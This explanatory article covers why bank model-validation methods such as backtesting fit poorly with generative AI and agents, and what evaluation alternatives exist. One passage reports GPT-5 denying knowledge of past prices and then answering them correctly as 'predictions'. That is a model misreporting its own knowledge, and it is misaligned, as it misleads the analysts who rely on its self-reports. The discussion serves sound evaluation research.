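# Why backtesting and outcome analysis fail for generative and agentic AI systems, and what can replace them

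## How models are validated against outcomes

Outcomes analysis checks a quantitative model by comparing its outputs with what happened. A backtest is outcomes analysis on a past period that the model's builders did not use. A lender that scores loan applicants can check a year later which borrowers stopped paying. A bank that estimates how much it could lose on its trading positions the next day can compare that estimate with the day's actual profit or loss. Banks routinely did this by the mid-1990s, and their supervisors now tie capital requirements to the results.

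Backtesting suits models that produce numbers about future events. It is poorly suited to the systems banks and other firms now also use to write text or carry out tasks. A letter to a customer usually contains no forecast, and a program that issues a refund changes the account that someone would later use to judge it. Firms therefore need other evidence that such systems work, such as graders that score outputs, automatic checks on finished tasks, monitoring in use, estimates from old logs, simulations and randomised comparison. Even where backtesting works, it provides fairly modest evidence, which is useful to know when judging these alternatives.

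### The supervisory definitions

The standard definitions come from *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions "to process input data into quantitative estimates". A method that took expert opinion as input could count as a model, provided its output was a number.

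Validation, in the same letter, is the work of verifying that a model performs as expected, in line with its design objectives and business uses. It has three core elements:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the design, the documentation and the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, and ask whether the builders' judgement agrees with published research and sound industry practice.
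- Ongoing monitoring. Staff confirm that the bank has implemented the model properly, and check whether changes in products, clients or markets call for adjusting or replacing it. They may also compare its results with estimates from alternative models, which the agencies call benchmarking.
- Outcomes analysis. Staff compare the model's outputs with the corresponding actual outcomes.

The Federal Reserve defined back-testing in 2011 as a form of outcomes analysis with two extra conditions. The comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes must cover "a sample time period not used in model development", because a model will usually match the data it was fitted to. It must also run at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon, so a one-day forecast is compared with one day's result, and a one-year default probability with a year of repayments.

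A reviewer can assess conceptual soundness before any outcome exists, but the assessment is one expert's opinion of another's reasoning. Benchmarking compares a model with other models, which may all share the same mistake. The absence of outcomes analysis matters so much because only it compares the model with actual events, which can show that developers and reviewers were all wrong. The 2011 letter allowed for banks that could not use a key validation tool, for instance because they lacked data or observable prices. Under the letter, such a bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations and keep senior management fully informed of them. It could also restrict the model's use, rely on other models or add compensating controls.

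On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three elements. Outcomes analysis now "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes" to assess performance against the model's objectives and business use. The passage lists back-testing as one possible form, alongside outlier analysis and tests during development, and omits the two conditions from 2011. The choice among these forms depends on the model's objectives, methodology and available data.

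The new text is looser in other ways. The 2011 letter called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the 2026 guidance lets the timing vary with the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and the limits of the data. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk.

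### A backtest in full: the Basel test of trading losses

Neither letter specifies how many misses are too many. For one type of model, though, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, fixed every number in the test in advance in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The core of that test is still in force.

The model estimates value-at-risk, the loss that a set of trading positions should not exceed over a given period at a given level of confidence. If a bank reports a one-day 99% value-at-risk of $10 million, it is predicting that it will lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

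At the end of each day, the bank computes value-at-risk for the positions it holds. A day later it records the profit or loss. If the loss exceeds the value-at-risk figure, the day counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions over the latest twelve months, about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average.

Even here, the outcome must be defined with some care. The model estimates the risk of the positions held at the close of business, but the next day's profit figure also includes gains, losses and fees from new trades. The Basel Committee dealt with this partly by choosing a one-day horizon, because a large trading bank's portfolio changes too much over ten days for the comparison to be meaningful. It also urged banks to calculate the hypothetical profit or loss they would have made had their positions not changed. A bank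 can do this whatever its traders did, because market prices are recorded and it can revalue the original positions at those prices.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which sets out the current rules, requires banks to run the test on both versions and report the higher count of exceptions. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot compute the profit figure or the value-at-risk, so a bank gains nothing from gaps in its records.

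The statistics need one main assumption, that each day's result is independent of the others. If the true chance of an exception on any day is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is then the binomial formula

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model *p* is 0.01. The chance of no exceptions at all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these come to about 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of five or more. Roughly one correct model in nine will show at least five exceptions in a year through bad luck alone.

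If the true exception rate is 2%, twice what the bank claims, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions become 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. Together, these give a model that understates the frequency of large losses by half a 43.9% chance of producing a year that looks fine.

No single cut-off keeps both errors small, so the Committee set two. Zero to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, which raises no concern. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, now called amber, where the evidence is ambiguous. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The yellow zone starts at the lowest count where the probability that a correct model would produce that many exceptions or fewer is at least 95%. The red zone starts where that probability reaches at least 99.99%. The table follows from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's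 *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True exception rate | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of green (0–4) | Chance of yellow (5–9) | Chance of red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

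The test is good at detecting very inaccurate models but weak at detecting moderate error. A bank whose losses exceed the stated figure five times as often as they should will almost never stay in the green zone. But exactly five exceptions are only about 2.6 times as likely under a model with a 2% exception rate as under a correct one (17.7% against 6.7%). That result gives a supervisor who thought the model was probably sound some reason to doubt it, but not strong evidence that it is wrong.

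The errors that go undetected are also significant. According to the Basel Committee, if trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 14% above the 98th and nearly 25% above the 97th. A model with a 3% exception rate could therefore substantially understate risk and still pass as green about one year in eight.

More data would help. Under the same formula, a cut-off at 16 exceptions over 1,000 trading days would reject a correct model about 5% of the time and miss a 2% model about 15% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years. By then the bank will probably have revised its model, and the market of the first year may be a poor guide to the market of the fourth.

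Exceptions are also less independent than the formula assumes. They cluster when markets are turbulent, so ten exceptions from one crisis are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The Committee recognised this in 1996, when it allowed that a sudden shift in market behaviour might excuse a red result, though only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

A count of exceptions also doesn't show what caused them. The 1996 framework lists several possible causes: positions missing from the system, a miscalculated volatility, a model too coarse for some instruments, chance, markets that moved more than expected, or losses from trading after the model had run. Banks have to document and explain each exception because a reporting error in an overseas office calls for a different response than bad luck does.

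The results help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was a multiple of its value-at-risk. The multiplier started at 3 and rose to 3.4 at five exceptions, 3.85 at nine and 4 in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was fundamentally sound. Under the current rules, the multiplier ranges from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone, and the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

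The Basel Committee knew the backtest gave a weak signal but defended it anyway, preferring a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", to a standard based purely on judgement. That seems right, because anyone can use the table to work out how often the test will reject a sound model and how often it will pass a bad one. Any substitute for a backtest should also let people work out these two error rates, although this is harder to achieve than it looks.

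### What every backtest needs

The Basel test has five parts, and a backtest of any other model needs them too.

1. A stated prediction. The bank commits to a figure before the event, in a form that the event can contradict. "Losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days" qualifies. "The portfolio is prudently managed" does not.
2. An observed outcome. Something happens that corresponds to the prediction, and someone records it within a useful time. For trading losses this takes a day. For a thirty-year mortgage it can take decades, so lenders settle for a shorter window such as default within twelve months.
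3. A scoring rule. Two people with the same prediction and the same outcome must reach the same score. In the Basel test the rule is a subtraction and a yes or no.
4. Many comparable cases. One trading day says almost nothing about a 99% claim. The 250 days bear on it only if they resemble one another enough to count as repeated trials of the same thing.
5. A fixed model. The model that made the predictions has to be the one the bank will go on using, and its builders must not have seen the test period. Otherwise the score describes some other model, or describes the builders' memory of the past.

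The second and third parts together supply what statisticians and computer scientists call ground truth, the fact or agreed correct answer against which an output is scored. In the Basel test, the ground truth is a line in the bank's books, so the test is easy to run. A credit-scoring model can be tested the same way. It estimates a probability of default, the borrower repays or does not, and the lender has thousands of similar borrowers against which to check the estimates.

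### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software around it then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce text, images or other content in this way.

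An agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a database, a payment system or a web browser. Each action affects what the agent observes next. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. A system's policy is the rule, which may be random, by which it chooses its output or action in each situation. Each combination of model, prompt and tools is one policy, and changing any of the three creates another.

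If a customer tells her bank that she does not recognise a card charge, a language model might draft the reply, or an agent might look up the transaction, check the merchant's history, refund the money and cancel the card. Neither the reply nor the actions are predictions that the bank could check against next month's records.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, and its developers can backtest those probabilities on text that was not in its training data. This measures how well the model predicts text, but the bank needs to know whether the customer got the right answer. If the bank instead uses the same model to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, it can backtest the estimates in the ordinary way, by comparing them with actual defaults.

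### Where US rules stand

A footnote in SR 26-2, the US bank regulators' model guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI, so it applies to a credit-scoring model but not to an AI agent that acts on the score.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies give novelty as their reason. They take no position in the footnote on whether outcomes analysis could work for such systems. They tell banks to determine the appropriate controls through their own risk management and governance practices. A program that only drafts letters would have fit poorly even without the footnote, because the agencies still define a model by its "quantitative estimates".

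On 4 November 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a supervisory framework for evaluating how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the name that a recent executive order gave to the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, and it does not imply superhuman ability. The OCC notes that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest.

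Under the framework, the strength of controls depends on the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

The OCC's framework is permissive about validation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", with adaptations for systems that change quickly, behave non-deterministically or depend on a vendor's continuous updates. Monitoring may address "both average performance and low-frequency events" that could cause material harm. Monitoring both is sensible because a good average can hide a rare disaster, though the two require very different amounts of evidence. The framework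 creates no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster also notes, so it has no equivalent of the Basel red zone's automatic penalty.

Examiners had nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

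The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, also announced that the federal agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

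## Which conditions of a backtest fail for text and actions

A backtest measures how far a model's predictions were from what later happened. The owner of a system that acts needs to know the effects of its actions, and measuring those requires a different kind of record.

For a model that predicts, the quantity of interest is the expected loss:

E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here X is the information the model receives about a case, f(X) is its prediction, and Y is what later happens. The loss is a penalty for the gap between f(X) and Y, and E means the average over cases. Y is the same whatever the model predicts, so one record of X and Y can be used to test every model. For example, a bank that builds a new value-at-risk model today can score it on last year's trading days, because for practical purposes the market would have moved the same way whichever model the bank was running.

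For a system that acts, the quantity of interest is the value of its policy:

E[Y(policy(X))]

Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the system took action *a*. Each case has one possible outcome for each action, but the record holds only one of them.

Suppose a customer asks her bank to refund a $120 card charge she does not recognise. An AI agent reads her request and can refund the money, refuse, ask for evidence or pass the case to staff. It refunds her. The bank counts a case as a success if, six months later, the customer has not complained and nobody has found her claim to be false. A backtest needs a stated prediction, an observed outcome, a scoring rule, comparable cases and a fixed model, and the bank has trouble with all five.

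### No prediction and no single right answer

The refund is not a forecast, but the bank could also ask the agent for a forecast, such as a 90% probability that the charge was fraudulent, and backtest it. This would be useful, but it would test the agent's fraud estimates, not its decisions. An agent with accurate estimates can still refuse a refund to customers who are owed one under the bank's rules, or mislead them about their right to appeal.

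The reply to the customer has no obvious scoring rule either, because hundreds of different letters would be acceptable. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) write in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that judging such text requires either carefully designed metrics or expensive human annotation. The decision may also have several defensible answers. When the evidence is thin, the bank's rules could allow either a refund or a request for a receipt.

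Scoring an agent against past staff decisions measures how often it agrees with staff, not how often it is right. If staff decided 10% of past claims wrongly, an agent that made all the same decisions would score 100%, and one that decided every claim correctly would score 90%.

### The outcome of the action not taken

To know whether the refund was the better choice, the bank would have to see what the same customer would have done after a refusal. It can't, because nobody can observe the results of two different treatments on the same unit, in this case the customer. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

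Holland described two ways around it. The "scientific solution" is to assume that cases are alike. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on believes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. Nobody can fully test that assumption, and it would be doubtful if the light had been flickering all evening. The "statistical solution" estimates an average effect instead of an individual one, by comparing units that received one treatment with units that received the other. The bank could therefore learn what refunds change on average, but never what the refund changed for this customer. Its ordinary records don't show even the average effect, because staff chose whom to refund and presumably favored the more convincing claims.

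Courts and lenders had this problem long before agents existed. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it for the way decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether the defendant would return for a hearing.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lending example from a consulting job for a company that made very small loans. When the model would have rejected an applicant the loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. But there was no such record for applicants the model would have approved and the officer had rejected, because they never received a loan.

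The size of this gap is easy to work out. Let a wrongly approved loan cost 1 and a wrongly rejected one cost *c*. Each applicant whom only the model would approve either defaults, which makes the model worse than the officer by 1, or repays, which makes it better by *c*. If such applicants make up a share *s* of the total, the difference in average cost is uncertain by

(1 + c) × s

as D'Amour shows. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the model would approve 100 of 1,000 applicants whom officers rejected. Those 100 could raise the model's average cost by up to 0.10 or lower it by up to 0.05. Collecting another 10,000 records of the same kind would leave that range as wide as before.

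Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The algorithm picks the riskiest of them to count as detained, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. This works if the judges receive similar cases, and only for algorithms at least as strict as the most lenient judge.

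*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible values when the decision-maker saw something that the record omits. An exact estimate requires assuming that the record captures everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of yielding an observed outcome. Estimators that fill in missing outcomes from old logs generally rely on similar assumptions.

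The refund agent is harder to evaluate than the loan model. A lender knows that a rejected loan costs it nothing directly, but a refused refund has consequences of its own, so whenever the agent disagrees with what staff did, the outcome of its choice is unknown. Suppose the agent would have done what staff did in 800 of 1,000 old cases, and 720 of those went well. Its success rate across all 1,000 is then between 72% and 92%, depending on how its choices in the other 200 would have turned out.

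Even that range assumes, as D'Amour points out for loans, that the result depends only on the decision and not on how someone reached it. This is doubtful for text, because a considerate refusal letter may have a different effect from a curt one. If the wording counts as part of the action, the agent almost never takes the same action as staff did, so the bank can learn very little from the old cases.

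### Outputs that change the outcome

A bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, which they call performative. Ordinary theory scores a model on a fixed distribution of cases, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with settings θ. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

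PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with cases Z drawn from D(θ)

A backtest on old records uses cases that arose under some earlier model, so it can estimate the loss on the wrong distribution.

Waiting for new records is of limited help when a model's predictions change the outcomes it is tested against. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same example can be adapted to a group of borrowers, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose 70% would default if the bank gave them a neutral score of 50%, and each point of predicted risk above 50% raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points. If the model predicts 70%, then 74% default. Retrained on those results, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75% and matches the actual rate. A backtest would then show no error, although the model has raised the default rate by five points.

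A model that predicted 83% would have an even lower squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because it would push the default rate up to 77%, and outcomes are easier to predict the further their rate is from 50%. A model can therefore score well after launch because it made its own forecasts come true. Retraining may also never settle. The proof that it does requires a well-behaved loss and a population that does not react too strongly to the model.

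The refund agent affects outcomes more directly, since its action is part of the outcome. It also affects who asks for refunds. If customers learn that the agent refunds anything under $150 without questions, the bank should expect false claims for $149, which are rare in its records from before the launch. Perdomo and colleagues treat such strategic behaviour as a special case of performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, extends the idea to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small change to an input to get a different result.

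### Late results, unlike cases and short-lived versions

A complaint about a refund can take months to arrive, and a customer who moves her account may never say why. The missing results are also biased, because customers tend to complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but keep quiet when they are wrongly given one. An agent judged by complaints would therefore look better the more refunds it gave.

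The cases are also hard to pool. A $120 charge from an unknown shop and a $9,000 transfer to a relative test different things, so a high success rate on cases like the first is weak evidence about cases like the second. The agent may also handle identical requests differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) note in *Recursive Governance* that randomness enters at every step of an agent's reasoning, so it can call different tools in a different order each time. One round of validation therefore covers only the paths the agent took during that round.

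Narayanan and Nagaraj also argue that model risk management assumes a model has a stable identity, meaning that its weights, inputs and outputs stay the same until someone records a change. But a colleague can edit an agent's prompt outside the change process, and the vendor can replace the underlying language model without the bank doing anything. The agent's track record from before such a change does not automatically apply afterwards.

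Delayed outcomes make this worse. If refund cases take six months to settle and the vendor replaces the model every three months, the bank never has a settled case for the version in use. It can pool cases from several versions to get a larger sample, but the score then describes a mixture of systems that the bank will not run again. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) conclude in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a version change should trigger a new validation. That seems right, though the bank would have to validate each version before its outcomes are known.

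### Numbers without a scoring rule

Asking for a number does not always solve the problem. Suppose the bank wants a forecast of expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average loss from refund errors on the worst 1% of days. Value-at-risk is only the loss threshold at which those days begin.

A scoring rule suits a quantity if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true value. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a rule exists. Squared error suits the mean, and value-at-risk also has suitable rules. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proved that expected shortfall has none.

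No scoring rule can always give the best expected score to the correct forecast of the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. Suppose the loss under scenario A is always $3, while under scenario B it is $6 a quarter of the time and otherwise zero. The worst half of outcomes averages $3 in both, so under such a rule a forecast of $3 would get the best expected score in each. It would also do so if a coin toss chose between A and B, because the expected score would be the average of the two. But the worst half of that mixture averages $3.75, so a wrong forecast would get the best expected score.

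It follows, according to *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), that comparing the errors of two competing forecasts of such a quantity cannot show which is better, whatever the error measure. Fissler and Ziegel provided a partial repair in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) by proving that value-at-risk and expected shortfall can be scored as a pair. But *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) lists the variance and the mode as further quantities that have no scoring rule of their own, and proves a stronger negative result for some measures of extreme tails.

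A badly matched scoring rule can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the data and gave the true mean each day, another always forecast 5, and another always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, but the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the constant 5 had a lower relative error (0.87 against 0.97). A badly chosen grade for refund letters could likewise rank the worse system first.

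### What a bank can still score against facts

Many language-model tasks still have a ground truth. If a model extracts the amount and date from a dispute form, a clerk can check them against the form. If it sorts requests into fraud claims and billing errors, the bank can compare its labels with agreed ones. Developers can run code against tests, which is strong evidence if the tests are good. The bank can backtest a forecast if the model's training data contained nothing about the test period. Bhattacharyya and colleagues make a similar distinction between bounded outputs, such as classifications and extracted answers, and newly generated text.

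The refund agent performs several steps of this kind, such as reading the amount, identifying the merchant and checking whether the claim was made in time. Scoring these steps takes little effort and will catch many errors, but it won't show whether the bank should have paid.

Some risk managers keep outcomes analysis as a heading and put new tests under it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues follow the structure of the 2011 US guidance, and their outcomes analysis covers:

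- performance metrics, and whether the model reproduces its outputs
- robustness and overfitting
- patterns of error, including under stressed conditions
- invented facts
- offensive language

These tests are sensible, but none requires a comparison with what later happened. A refund letter could pass them all even if the refund was a mistake. The old heading may therefore mislead a senior manager who reads that outcomes analysis is complete.

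Banks also disagree about whether to validate language models at all. Risk.net, a trade publication, canvassed 13 banks for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026) and found that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decide based on the level of risk. The article appeared four days before the new US guidance.

### Proposals to extend model risk management to agents

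Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, start from credit risk. Banks compute the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the exposure lost in a default, times the exposure. The version for agents is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

where the blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm times the share that the bank fails to reverse.

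Suppose the refund agent takes 20 steps per request, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong payment. The chance of at least one wrong payment per request is about 2%. If wrong payments cost $100 each, and the bank detects 80% of them and recovers half of those it detects, the average severity is $60. The expected harm is about $1.20 per request if the error touches one account, and about $60 if it touches fifty.

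Multiplying averages in this way can badly understate the risk, because an attacker can raise all three factors at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The inputs were illustrative, so these figures show that the effect can be large but don't estimate its size at any bank.

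They also argue that irreversible harm has no equivalent of capital, since a reserve cannot recall leaked data, and that only prevention works against it. The proof assumes that human review cannot stop the irreversible action. They acknowledge that the result weakens if a reviewer has some chance of stopping it.

To use the formula, a bank would need the rate of harmful actions per step, the share of harm it can reverse, the reach of each permission and the cost of an attack. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these quantities the central open problem. There is little data on past frequencies, and attackers try to make it obsolete.

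*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) treats an agent as a control problem. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to possible states and acts on them, which changes what it sees next. Risk comes from the losses that follow from those actions. In the paper's case study, a language model estimates which of four conditions the stock market is in but does not choose trades, and a statistical filter smooths the estimates from day to day. The study therefore mostly tests the prediction part of the problem. It compares the estimates with rule-of-thumb labels derived from market movements, which Dixon does not regard as ground truth.

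For controls such as human approval, Dixon suggests measuring effectiveness as one minus the ratio of incidents after the control to incidents before it. A fall from 100 unauthorised actions a year to 20 gives 0.8. A fall from 5 to 1 gives the same figure on much weaker evidence, and either fall might have happened without the control. Dixon's approach needs realised losses, labels assigned after the fact, and incident counts from before and after the control. It also measures extreme losses by expected shortfall, as Nagaraj and Lee do, and rival forecasts of expected shortfall alone cannot be ranked by their errors.

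Narayanan and Nagaraj would replace the periodic list of models with a live map of which agents depend on which. When an agent fails validation, the system would block every agent that depends on it. Each agent in the riskiest tier would need at least 500 recorded reasoning traces as a baseline for detecting drift. In a simulation with 17 agents, a common way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in that tier, and a better-matched threshold avoided this. Such monitoring can detect that the refund agent no longer reasons as it did when the bank approved it, but judging whether its decisions were good at that time requires evidence of the kinds listed below.

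| Condition that fails | In the refund case | Method meant to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated prediction | The agent pays or refuses and forecasts nothing | Grade the reply, or check the state of the account afterwards |
| One right answer | Many letters, and sometimes several decisions, are acceptable | Graders with written criteria; end-state checks that accept any valid route |
| An outcome for every action | Nobody sees what a refusal would have led to | Estimates from old logs; randomised comparison |
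| Outcomes unaffected by the system | Customers change what they claim | Randomised comparison and monitoring in live use |
| Prompt, complete results | Complaints take months and false claims stay hidden | Quick surrogate measures, checked against later outcomes |
| Comparable cases | Requests differ, and so do the agent's paths through them | Repeated runs on fixed or simulated situations |
| A fixed model | The vendor or a colleague changes the system | Re-run a standard set of tests on each version |
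| A scoring rule for the number | Expected shortfall has none of its own | Score it together with value-at-risk |

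## Backtests on a past the model has already read

Forecasting and trading avoid most of the refund agent's problems. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, and a trading agent's profit is recorded in its account. An analyst can also work out what a different trade would have earned, because market prices are public and a small trade barely moves them. But a backtest also needs a test period that the model's training data doesn't cover, and a language model released in 2026 has been trained on text about 2022, including how that year's events turned out.

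Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the simulated date reaches the system under test through its training or inputs. It can make a weak forecaster look strong, and it is hard to prevent.

### How later information gets in

The most direct way for a model to learn past outcomes is through its training data. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US facts, such as a month's inflation rate or a company's month-end share price. After controls for easy strategies, such as repeating last month's value, guessing scores about 27%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76%.

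Analysts often try to exclude such knowledge by asking the model what it knows, but this works badly. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts, but it correctly answered 61% of those it denied knowing. Telling the model to answer as of a past date works no better. This instruction cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the correct option, $55.51, which a backtest would count as a good forecast.

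Testing only on events after the vendor's stated training cutoff is safer, though the stated date is imprecise. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found that models' knowledge effectively ended as much as eight months before the stated date, so the rule can waste usable data. It is worse when a model knows about events after the stated date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to give the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November, although it may have guessed. They recommend testing only on events at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release. Analysts can also measure the cutoff themselves with *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 new financial questions for each month since January 2023 and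 shows where a model's accuracy drops.

A model can benefit from hindsight without recalling a specific outcome. Jia gave 15 models monthly economic data with and without the date, and compared how often they made pessimistic calls in crisis months and in calm ones. Adding the date widened the difference in all six 2026 models. When Jia attached the wrong date to the data, the models were more pessimistic if that date fell in a crisis.

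Web search can also expose a model to information from after the simulated date. Forecasting systems usually search the web, so analysts set the search engine to return only pages from before that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. On Google, 71% of questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% returned at least one that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages, and it matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134.

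El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show current news. A 2016 article carried a link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Dates on pages are wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
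- Silence can be informative. A timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025 listed no war, so a model could infer that none had happened by 2024.

Leaking pages can improve a model's score considerably. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, one of OpenAI's open models averaged 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with strongly leaking ones. This probably overstates the usual effect, because the model saw only the leaking pages, about five per question, while a real system would also see dozens of clean ones.

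Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, isolated leakage through search by using questions that resolved after every tested model's training cutoff. They split each model's reasoning into separate claims and weighted each claim by its effect on the forecast. With date-filtered search, 17% to 19% of that weight rested on information from after the simulated forecast date. Adding a step that checked each claim's date and discarded late claims reduced this share to about 3% to 4%.

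Even a search engine that returned only pages written before the cutoff date would rank them using present-day knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

The questions can also leak their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an analyst put that question into a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was already settled in 2025, the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in this way. They suggest using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

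Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way, and even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

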